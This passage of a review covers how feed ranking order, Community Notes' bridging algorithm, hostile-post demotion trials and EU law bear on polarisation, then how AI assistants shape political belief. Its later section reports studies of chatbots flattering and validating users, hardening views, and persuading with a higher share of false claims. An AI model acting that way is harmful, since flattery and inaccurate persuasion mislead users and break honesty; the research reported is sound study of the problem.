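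This example depends on the recommender giving old clicks as much weight as new ones. If it counts only the past week, the first post stops affecting recommendations directly after a week, though it may still affect them indirectly through likes on posts it helped bring in. Real systems use both recent and older activity, so the size of the effect has to be measured.

Tests with artificial accounts show that a partisan history changes recommendations. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 experiments in which new TikTok accounts were trained on either Democratic or Republican content. The researchers collected more than 280,000 recommendations over 27 weeks and found that the two kinds of account received systematically different partisan content. To test whether order matters, researchers could train accounts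 on both kinds of content, half of them in each order, and check whether the difference disappears.

Engagement can also be a poor measure of what users want to see. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* found that X's algorithm amplifies posts that conflict with many users' values, especially Democrats' values. This is possibly because Democrats reply to such posts to argue with them, and the algorithm counts the replies as interest and shows more of these posts. An early argument could then fill a user's feed with her opponents' posts. The researchers found evidence consistent with this feedback loop but say nobody has yet tested whether it causes the amplification.

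### The order of recommendations and creators' audiences

*The Order of Recommendation Matters* (Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that separates the order of exposure from the amount more cleanly than any of these experiments. The model assumes that all users agree on which content creators are better, and that a user follows a recommended creator only if that creator is better than everyone the user already follows.

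Suppose Cara makes better videos than Dan. A user who sees Dan first and Cara second follows both, but a user who sees them in the opposite order follows Cara and never follows Dan. Both users follow the better creator, but Dan's audience depends on the order in which users see the two.

When a platform recommends creators in proportion to their follower counts, the effect of this kind of early luck can grow. Jaoua and colleagues propose dividing new users into equal groups, one for each ordered pair of creators, and showing each group its pair in the first two rounds. With three creators and six users, the best creator has four followers after those rounds, the second-best has three and the weakest has two.

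An outcome is fair to a creator here if she ranks at least as high in audience size as in quality. In simulations with 100 creators and 49,500 users, each creator had a fair outcome in at least 80% of runs with the ordered pairs. With popularity-based recommendations alone, the worst-affected creator had a fair outcome in 57% of runs.

Timing also mattered. When Jaoua and colleagues started the simulation with real film ratings, the advantage disappeared once the platform had about 5% of the ratings history. Some unfair outcomes could not be corrected. For example, if everyone already follows the best and third-best creators, nobody will ever follow the second-best.

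The model's results don't apply directly to polarisation, because its users share the same tastes, hold no political opinions and never unfollow anyone. If people choose political commentators in a similar way, early recommendations could determine whether moderates or hard-liners gain the larger audience. But partisans may follow anyone on their own side, even if they already follow better commentators.

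### Tipping points

Lasting effects on individuals could add up to a change in a whole group that is hard to undo. Macy, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Polarization and tipping points*, simulated a legislature with two parties of 50 members who hold opinions on ten issues. Each member meets others at random and moves either towards or away from their positions. The distance between two members is:

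D = β × (party distance) + (1 − β) × (distance on the issues)

Party distance is 0 within a party and 1 between parties, and β is the importance of party identity. The chance that one member moves towards another is:

P = 1/(1 + e^(10(D − (1 − α))))

Here α is intolerance of disagreement, and setting β to 0 removes the effect of party identity. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.5, two members of different parties who are only 0.2 apart on the issues have a 73% chance of attraction. Setting β to 0 raises that chance to 99%. If they have already drifted 0.9 apart, the same change raises it only from 8% to 12%, because their disagreement on the issues is by then enough to make attraction unlikely.

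This is why timing matters in the model. With α at 0.1, the parties came back together only after party identity fell far below the level that had caused polarisation. With α at 0.3, they stayed apart even when party identity fell to zero, much as a complete split in the double-clique model persists no matter how far contact falls. A common threat, on which everyone agrees at first, could reunite the parties if it was important enough. In an intermediate range, the same settings could lead to either recovery or deeper division.

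In *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society*, Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues (2021) found that polarisation was similarly hard to reverse in a model of social identity. Neither result shows that real electorates have passed a tipping point. The legislature model relies on repulsive influence, for which the experimental evidence is weak. Its creators have not fitted it to data, and they caution against assuming that it applies to voters or to affective polarisation.

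There is, however, experimental evidence that early opinions can decide which party takes which side. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) ran experiments with 4,581 people in several separate "worlds", reported in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*. Participants took turns saying whether they agreed with statements on social issues. In the worlds with social influence, each person first learned whether Democrats or Republicans had so far agreed more.

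*The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the answers to 20 of these statements in eight such worlds. For 19 of the 20, the party less inclined to agree without social influence ended up agreeing more than the other party in at least one world. Which party supported a statement therefore depended partly on who happened to answer first.

Other experiments did not produce this result. When people chose between two pictures or answered similar questions of taste, the less appealing option never won in the long run, even with an artificial lead of about 110 votes to 10. Gelastopoulos and colleagues explain the difference by comparing two quantities. The first, d, is the gap between the options' chances of being chosen when they are equally popular. The second, M, is how much an option's chance jumps when it goes from just behind to just ahead. An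 early lead can last if M is greater than d.

Suppose 45% of people choose option A and 55% choose option B when the two are level, so d is 0.1. If M is 0.2, a narrow lead raises A's share of new choices to 55%, which is enough to keep it ahead. Under the theory, A then has at least a 13% chance of winning permanently, although most people would choose B on its merits. Across three sets of experiments, the less appealing option won at least once in 28 of the 29 cases where M exceeded d, and in only 5 of the 26 where it did not.

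Feeds that display like counts or rank posts by popularity also signal what other people think. A platform might therefore have most influence in the first hours of a debate, such as one about a new tram line, before either party settles on a position. But participants in the party experiments learned directly which side was ahead, and different people gave the first answers in each world. The experiments show that a group's early history can affect the positions its members eventually take, but they do not show that changing the order in which the same people see the same posts would have that effect.

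## Ranking for approval across groups, and what platforms have deployed

To plan an order of exposure, a platform has to estimate each user's opinion, decide where that opinion should end up, and keep the user reading until it gets there. It could instead change the criteria it uses to rank posts, which doesn't require tracking anyone's views.

The case for ranking by approval across groups starts with evidence that engagement ranking amplifies divisive posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm favoured with those in a chronological feed. The algorithm's tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, which is like moving from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Among political tweets, those the algorithm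 favoured also expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations (about the 77th percentile). The algorithm's choices made readers feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations. The study measured reactions to individual tweets, so it doesn't show whether this effect lasted.

Bridging-based ranking rewards approval from people who usually disagree. A post needs a favourable reaction from people who normally reject posts like it, whereas under engagement ranking even an angry reply helps. The best-documented use is on X, where bridging determines which corrections appear under posts, not which posts appear in the feed.

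### How Community Notes measures agreement

In X's Community Notes programme (originally called Birdwatch), volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. According to X, a note appears once enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. The system infers those points of view from past ratings, using a method first described in *Birdwatch* (2022).

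Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, describes the current version. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The model predicts how contributor u will rate note n:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is a general mean, the same for every rating.
- iᵤ is the rater term, which is higher for people who rate most notes helpful.
- iₙ is the note term, which measures how helpful people find the note once the model has accounted for everything else.
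- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

The system chooses values that bring its predictions close to the real ratings, while penalising large values. The penalty on the note term is five times the penalty on the viewpoints, so the model attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where it can, and the note term accounts for the rest. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, describe this as separating ideology from note quality. A note appears only if its note term is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is between −0.5 and +0.5, and it passes some further checks.

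Suppose two notes have 40 ratings each. For simplicity, every left-leaning rater has a viewpoint of −1 and every right-leaning rater +1, all raters are equally lenient (so the rater term is zero), and μ is 0.2.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the left | 14 of 20 | 36 of 36 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the right | 14 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| All "helpful" ratings | 70% | 90% |
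| Note's viewpoint | 0 | −0.5 |
| Note term before the penalty | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Note term after the penalty (approximate) | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The model predicts that a left-leaning rater will give note B a rating of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and a right-leaning rater will give it 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0, which matches the ratings exactly. Viewpoint explains the whole difference between the sides, so the note's own score is only 0.3. Note A appears and note B does not, although more people liked B.

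The penalty has about the same effect as adding nine ratings of zero, so it matters less as real ratings accumulate. With 20 ratings in the same proportions, note A would have scored 0.35 and stayed hidden.

Laprevotte points out that, under this formula, a favourable rating can lower a note's score if the rater is generous with everyone. Suppose five more people rate note A helpful, but the model already predicted 0.7 from each of them because they like most notes. Each adds only 0.3 to the total, less than the 0.40 average that the note has to maintain, and the score falls to just under 0.40. The note could then lose its status, which can change for two weeks after someone writes the note.

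### What happened when X changed the rule

Community Notes used a form of majority rule until 28 February 2022. According to the reconstruction in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026), a note counted as helpful if at least 84% of raters approved of it. Under this rule, note B would have passed and note A would have failed.

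Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the change. Under the old rule, the contributors' estimated viewpoints formed two distinct camps. This division weakened over the following months, and a measure of how neatly contributors split into two opposing groups fell from 0.74 to 0.65. But contributors also became more negative about one another's work, with the share of negative interactions rising from 32% to 39%.

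The change may not have caused either shift. The programme was growing at the time, although the results were similar among contributors who were active in both periods. Bertani and colleagues suggest that the programme's incentives might explain the extra negativity. New contributors must rate notes in line with the eventual consensus before they can write their own, and spotting a flaw takes less effort than checking a source. Ten independent evaluators gave the later notes higher scores on average, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.155). The study covers the volunteers who rate notes, so it cannot show whether people who read the notes became less polarised.

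The new rule also left more notes without a verdict. According to Laprevotte, only about 9% of notes on X are published, and they appear 26 hours after the post on average. Bertani and colleagues put the half-life of reposts at about six hours, so most of a post's audience has usually seen it before the note appears. Many notes fail only because they have too few ratings. Of 529,847 unpublished notes that met every other condition in Laprevotte's reconstruction, about a third would eventually pass if later ratings resembled the existing ones. But among the older notes in that third, 44% received no more ratings from established contributors after the first day.

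Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X has already published. In tests on past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X published over about ten months. A single established account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted in the tests, down from 24.4% under X's system, but a group of five accounts could get 17.7% of its chosen notes published, up from 4.0%.

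The delay is a bigger problem for a feed than for corrections. If a platform waited for both sides to react before promoting a post, the post would often be out of date by the time it qualified. A bridging feed would probably have to predict approval instead, as engagement ranking already predicts clicks.

### Which disagreements count

To rank posts by approval across groups, a platform must first define the groups. X infers each rater's side from the ratings, but its designers assumed that people disagree along only one line. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) tested this assumption by refitting X's model to 212.9 million ratings and allowing a second line. The first line separated left from right. They interpret the second, which is largely independent of the first, as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Adding the second line improved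 predictions of ratings not used to fit the model, whereas adding a third improved them little.

Suppose two left-wing contributors, one who trusts the health ministry and one who doesn't, both approve of a note about a vaccine. They agree on the note despite a real disagreement about the ministry, but they have the same position on a single left-right line, so their approval doesn't count as agreement across groups.

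The second line also helps predict which notes appear. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided people politically. X published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second line, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. Some of the withheld notes may be less helpful, so X was not necessarily wrong to withhold them, and Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether such notes should appear. X has kept to one line to avoid reading patterns into sparse data, and expects to add more as the data grow.

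Groups could also differ by topic. In *Constructing Political Coordinates*, Earl, Ding and colleagues (2025) simulated news readers who might lean left on abortion and right on trade, and recommended articles that readers with different leanings had chosen. Their system adds opposing articles rather than looking for articles that both sides like, but grouping readers by topic would also suit a bridging system. A platform would then need enough ratings on every topic to know where people stand.

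Another objection is that bridging hides claims one side would rather not hear. Note B in the table might be the more accurate of the two, but the formula uses only who agreed with whom, so a correct note about a popular politician can fail because his supporters reject it. Bertani and colleagues cite evidence that notes on the most polarising posts are less likely to reach a consensus, so the method may work worst where the groups are furthest apart.

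A community that makes up 2% of raters is too small to count as a side, so its objections hardly affect a note that everyone else likes. The rule that newcomers must match the consensus may also discourage its members from rating honestly. Small languages have too few raters. X published 7.76% of Greek notes, but Andreou and Sirivianos calculate that it would have published 11.68%, slightly above the global rate, if those notes had received as many ratings as others do.

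Ranking by approval across groups might also favour bland material. Community Notes partly avoids this because a note must reach a fixed score to appear. With μ at 0.2, a vague note that everybody rates "somewhat helpful" has a note term of at most 0.3, which is too low. A feed has no such threshold because it always has to put something first, so inoffensive posts such as sunset photographs could rank above political ones. A platform could limit the problem by comparing political posts only with each other.

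### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Ranking can also penalise hostility directly, which doesn't require the platform to know who disagrees with whom. The clearest test is the trial on X that moved hostile posts up or down, described in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024). A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and sent it to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other side. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants saw before the intervention.

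The trial took place in the summer of 2024. Each person took part for ten days, and their feed stayed the same for the first three. Over the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one group and added hostile posts from the user's own side to the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group. The day after the trial ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 to 100.

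| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the trial, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party | +2.1 points | −2.5 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small. But the effects are in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts are the cause, and the effect did not differ detectably between the parties. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

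The posts moved so far down that participants rarely reached them, so the trial mainly tested a change in content rather than order. The group that received extra hostile posts saw nothing new from the other party. Its members felt colder towards their opponents after reading more attacks by their own side. Neither bounded confidence nor repulsion from opponents would explain this change.

### Five alternative feeds

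Stray and colleagues tested five altered feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, each of which rewarded something different. The table shows each feed's effect on affective polarisation in standard deviations.

| Ranking | Change to the feed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
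| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy stereotypes, such as liberals taking a typically conservative view | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with others that both parties' supporters should value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted credible news, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

All five estimates were in the direction of less polarisation, so the three non-significant ones may reflect small effects rather than none. The names are a little misleading. In the first two rankings, "bridging" refers to a post's wording, as scored by a classifier. Diverse Approval is the closest to bridging-based ranking in the sense used for Community Notes, but it relied on a language model's guess about what an average Republican and an average Democrat would like, rather than real approval from both sides, and it had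 no clear effect. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for promoting constructive posts while demoting hostile ones, and for adding news, than for bridging itself.

Part of the overall improvement also came from people cooling towards their own party, which narrows the gap between the parties' ratings even if people like their opponents no more than before. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Support for partisan violence and empathy between the parties did not change significantly.

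### What diversity costs in engagement

Such changes may reduce engagement, which matters to a platform that earns money from attention. The simple model in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, in which one-sided content drives users to the extremes, also illustrates this trade-off. Opinions lie between 0 and 1 and move a little towards each item a user sees. To maximise engagement, the platform shows items at 1 to everyone above 0.5 and items at 0 to everyone below.

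If the platform instead picks one item in five at random from the whole range, the items shown to a user above the midpoint average 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so her opinion settles around 0.9. A user below the midpoint similarly settles around 0.1, which makes the gap between them a fifth smaller than before. In the model, engagement is proportional to the user's opinion multiplied by the item's position, so the first user's engagement falls from 1 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, a loss of 19%. In simulations with 100 users, more randomness also reduced both polarisation and engagement.

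Adding diversity with random items reduces clicks, because most of them don't interest the user. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* recommends choosing the most relevant items that still give each viewpoint a minimum of exposure. Suppose a user looks at the first post in her feed 90% of the time, the second 50% and the third 20%, and her chances of clicking on them when she sees them are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. That makes 1.35 expected clicks per visit. If the platform replaces the third post with a random one from the other side that she has a 0.1 chance of clicking on, the total falls to 1.23. If it instead picks a post from the other side about her favourite hobby, with a 0.6 chance of a click, the total is 1.33.

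This method also affects order. A feed usually loses the fewest clicks when it meets the minimum by placing opposing posts as low as the rule allows. A platform that adopted such a rule to increase diversity might therefore show opposing views late in each session without anyone having decided that later exposure is better.

In the model, engagement depends entirely on agreement, but people also respond to things that enrage them. In practice, the effect on engagement varied between platforms. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Diverse Approval was the exception and reduced time on X.

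Reports of the trial that moved hostile posts are less consistent. In the 2024 version of the paper, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the later version in *Science*, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog adds that they reacted slightly more often to the posts they saw.

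Across the five rankings in the challenge, an index of users' experiences fell by 0.038 standard deviations. The fall was largest for Add News (0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064), while the ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones caused no significant fall. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news is unpleasant to read, and that the replacement posts may have displaced ones from accounts people had chosen to follow. On these results, demoting hostile posts while promoting constructive ones looks like the better choice for a company, since it reduced polarisation about as much as adding news did and annoyed users less.

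### What the platforms run

On X, a note needs approval from people who disagree, while the feed still relies on each user's engagement history. According to xAI's *x algorithm* (2026), updated on 15 May, a model based on the company's Grok language model ranks all the posts. LexisNexis quotes xAI as saying it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature". PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that Elon Musk promised to publish updated code every four weeks, which should help outsiders notice changes.

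Since July 2025, X has also let outside developers submit notes written by language models, and human contributors rate these notes like any others. This increases the number of notes but not the number of people willing to rate them, and ratings were already in shorter supply.

Meta adopted X's notes algorithm in 2025 for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta's *Community Notes* explains that the system looks for agreement among contributors who normally disagree, as judged only by their past ratings. Contributors' ratings start to count after their tenth rating. Laprevotte puts the share of notes that Meta publishes at 6%, even lower than on X.

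Meta asked the Oversight Board, the body it set up to review its content decisions, about extending the programme beyond the United States. The board replied in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026) that notes could improve discussion if they were numerous, fast and hard to manipulate. It warned against introducing them under repressive governments, during crises or around some elections. Meta says in *Community Notes PAO* (2026) that it will partly implement the board's first recommendation.

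YouTube and TikTok have piloted similar notes. Bluesky gives users more control over ranking by letting them choose among feeds that other people have built. If a developer built a bridging feed, or one that introduced opposing views in a particular order, users could subscribe to it, though those who did would probably be the people who least needed it.

As X describes them, neither Community Notes nor the feed model deliberately orders users' exposure to other communities. Community Notes determines whether a correction appears under a post. The feed model scores each post independently of the others, so it cannot use one post to prepare a user for the next. However, the published code might not reveal a private experiment.

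### What EU law requires

Companies may be reluctant to adopt a ranking that holds less of users' attention. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* (2026) reports an online experiment in which simple changes to curation affected the beliefs people formed. One of the researchers, Jason Burton, suggests that regulation may be necessary because alternative algorithms could threaten the platforms' business model.

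The European Union already regulates recommender systems through the Digital Services Act. Four of its articles matter most here:

- **Article 27** requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main criteria their recommenders use. If users can choose between several rankings, the platform has to make it easy to switch.
- **Article 34** requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess at least once a year the serious risks their services create. These include harm to public debate and elections, and the assessment has to consider the recommender's role.
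- **Article 35** requires the same platforms to reduce those risks, for example by testing and adapting their algorithms.
- **Article 38** requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, meaning automated analysis of a user's personal data to predict things such as her interests.

None of these articles mentions polarisation or requires platforms to show people opposing views. Article 35 comes closest to requiring a change in the criteria platforms use to rank content, but only if a platform or the European Commission concludes that the ranking endangers public debate. Most of the trials on individuals found small effects, which makes such a danger hard to prove.

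Removing profiling from a feed does not necessarily make its users less divided either. A chronological feed satisfies Article 38, but switching to one hardly changed users' opinions in the experiment on X's feed.

Enforcement has so far concerned transparency and user choice more than how platforms rank posts. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram a direct way to choose a feed without profiling, and to stop the apps from undoing that choice. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its paid blue check marks, its advertisement archive and its obstacles to researchers' access to public data. The following month it widened a separate investigation of X to cover the risks of its recommender, including the move to a system based on Grok.

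## AI assistants as sources of political and social belief

Many people now ask an AI assistant about politics instead of waiting for a feed to bring them an answer. ChatGPT alone had a billion weekly users by 2026 (Conlon and Schwardmann, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026). Unlike a feed, which selects posts that other people have written, an assistant writes its own text and bases each reply on what the user has said so far, and sometimes on earlier conversations. A single model also answers millions of people, often in much the same way, whereas a feed draws on thousands of authors.

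An AI assistant that agrees with each user could become a private echo chamber, while one with a political slant could push all its users in the same direction. Suppose one group's average support for a fuel tax is 30 out of 100 and another's is 70. An assistant that agrees with both groups might move them to 25 and 75, widening the gap from 40 to 50. If the assistant favours the tax and moves everyone a tenth of the way towards 80, the groups end at 35 and 71. Polarisation falls because the gap shrinks to 36, but one company's product has raised average support from 50 to 53.

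### Sycophancy and extreme opinions

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception. In an experiment described in an earlier version of the paper (2025), people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got sycophantic replies were more certain they had been right and less willing to make amends. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's perspective.

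*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the main experiments on politics, which involved 3,285 people, four language models and four topics, including gun control and abortion. Iyer reports that a short conversation with a chatbot told to validate people's views made those views 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. A chatbot told to disagree made views 2.28 points less extreme. One-sided facts caused the shift in opinion, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the ones that disagreed as highly biased.

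However, GPT-4o without special instructions did not make views significantly more extreme. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports another trial, in which GPT-4 tried to make 1,968 people either more or less confident of their views on issues such as housing and immigration, or talked about something other than politics. It reduced their confidence, for up to 21 days, but did not increase it. Both studies therefore found that a chatbot can weaken opinions by arguing against them, but only the first found that it can harden them by arguing in their favour.

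Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary assistant before making a final choice, and others decided without one.

The assistant was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no assistant. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82.3% expected the gap to widen. A version with stronger instructions to be sycophantic narrowed the gap less, but did not widen it compared with no assistant.

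The likely reason is that even a slanted reply contains information the user lacked. Someone who already knows three arguments for her view and none against learns more from an opposing argument than from a fourth supporting one. But Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that opposing arguments carried extra weight. They suggest that regular users expect some flattery and take it into account. Most of their tasks were also unrelated to politics, where people may have more reason to resist the other side's arguments.

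Users find it harder to discount an assistant's flattery when they cannot check its answers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to work out a hidden rule from examples. An ordinary chatbot behaved much like one told to provide examples that fitted the user's guess, and its users became more confident. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into false confidence, because the assistant validates each claim and the user then makes a bolder one.

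Part of the disagreement comes from researchers using "sycophancy" to mean different things. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that the term has covered agreeing with false claims, endorsing someone's behaviour, supporting their politics and failing to question how they frame a problem. A model could do one of these often and another rarely.

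Commercial pressure may not push assistants towards ever more flattery. Participants in experiments by Rathje and colleagues preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found an extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Users may like about as much agreement as they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their participants' standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found similar sycophancy on average, with no increase over time.

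### A slant that many users share

An AI assistant can influence opinions without being told to persuade. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events influenced readers' social and political opinions. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that this happened even when the questions were neutral and the facts were accurate. Apparently, the choice of what to include in a summary and how to describe events can be enough to influence readers.

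Deliberate framing has a similar effect. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people decided whether to change US defence spending. Those who talked to a chatbot that framed the issue around particular values chose different budgets from those who talked to a neutral one. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* covers a study of biased versions of ChatGPT with 299 Republicans and Democrats. The study used obscure issues such as covenant marriage, on which few people have firm views.

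Like the feed trials, these experiments measure effects on individuals, so they cannot show what happens when friends, journalists and teachers have all read similar summaries.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence that an assistant can change a firmly held belief comes from a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why, then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026) reports that belief fell by 19.4%, compared with 2.9% in a control group, and that the effect was just as large two months later.

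To find out why, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two further experiments with 2,193 people, reported in *Just the Facts*. In the first, which used GPT-4, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then changed one feature at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
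| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only removing the facts made a clear difference. The other comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so disclosing the AI's purpose might still weaken the effect somewhat. In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation and 1.4 points in the control group. A single tailored message had about 79% of the conversation's effect. Both experiments measured belief straight afterwards, so they replicate the original effect but don't test its persistence.

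These results are hard to reconcile with a sharp confidence threshold or with repulsion. The assistant contradicted people directly, without leading them through intermediate views, and belief fell even among those who had been most certain. But a conspiracy theory is a claim about facts, and people can accept that a document is fake more easily than they can accept a different view of how much tax is fair. The same researchers have also shown that language models can persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

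### Persuasion on political issues

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 AI models could shift the political opinions of 76,977 UK adults across 707 issues. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by an average of 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of its effect remained.

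The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and users may not notice. In later experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found almost no relationship between the share of false claims in a conversation and participants' sense that their partner had made things up.

These experiments compared recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders ranging from members of the public to champion debaters. The AI was more persuasive than every group, even after the debaters had received coaching. Its advantage over the debaters disappeared when it had to write at their speed and length, which suggests that the advantage came from supplying more claims. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI.

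Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. A shift of 1.9 points is still notable for a conversation of about 14 minutes.

Views of candidates are harder to move. In an experiment before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). About a third of the shift remained weeks later (PsyPost, *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*). Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

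Nobody yet knows whether an AI assistant's influence accumulates over repeated conversations. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the models' influence declined during the experiment, perhaps because people grew used to their style. A person who talks to the same assistant every day might become harder to persuade, or might trust it more.

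Chatbots can also reduce polarisation without persuading people to change their views. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports that affective polarisation fell when a chatbot defied people's expectations of its party, though their own opinions on the issues hardly changed. When a chatbot from participants' own party disagreed with them, polarisation fell mainly because they felt less warmly towards that party. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) asked 527 Americans to argue for or against their own view, either with a chatbot or in an essay, and found the chatbot was not consistently better than the essay at improving feelings towards the other side.

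### When the opposing view appears

Each message in a conversation can change the next. Suppose opinions on the fuel tax run from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour), and a user starts at +0.1. Each reply moves her a fifth of the way towards its position. The assistant gives five replies. In four it takes whichever side she currently favours, at a strength of 0.6, and in one it argues against the tax, at −0.6.

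If the opposing reply comes first, she moves to −0.04. The assistant then treats her as an opponent of the tax and agrees with her four times, which moves her to −0.37. If the opposing reply comes last, the four agreeing replies move her to about +0.40, and the opposing one brings her back only to +0.20. The timing of one reply determines which side she ends up on, and she moves further in that direction if the assistant keeps agreeing with her.

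If the other four replies supported the tax regardless of what she said, she would end at +0.34 with the opposing reply first and +0.20 with it last. That difference is an ordinary recency effect and would fade as the conversation continued. In this example, the order would have a lasting effect only if the assistant followed the user's views and the user started close to undecided. Someone who started at +0.3 would still favour the tax after an opposing first reply. The numbers are invented, and the effect would be weaker if the assistant gave some arguments for both sides.

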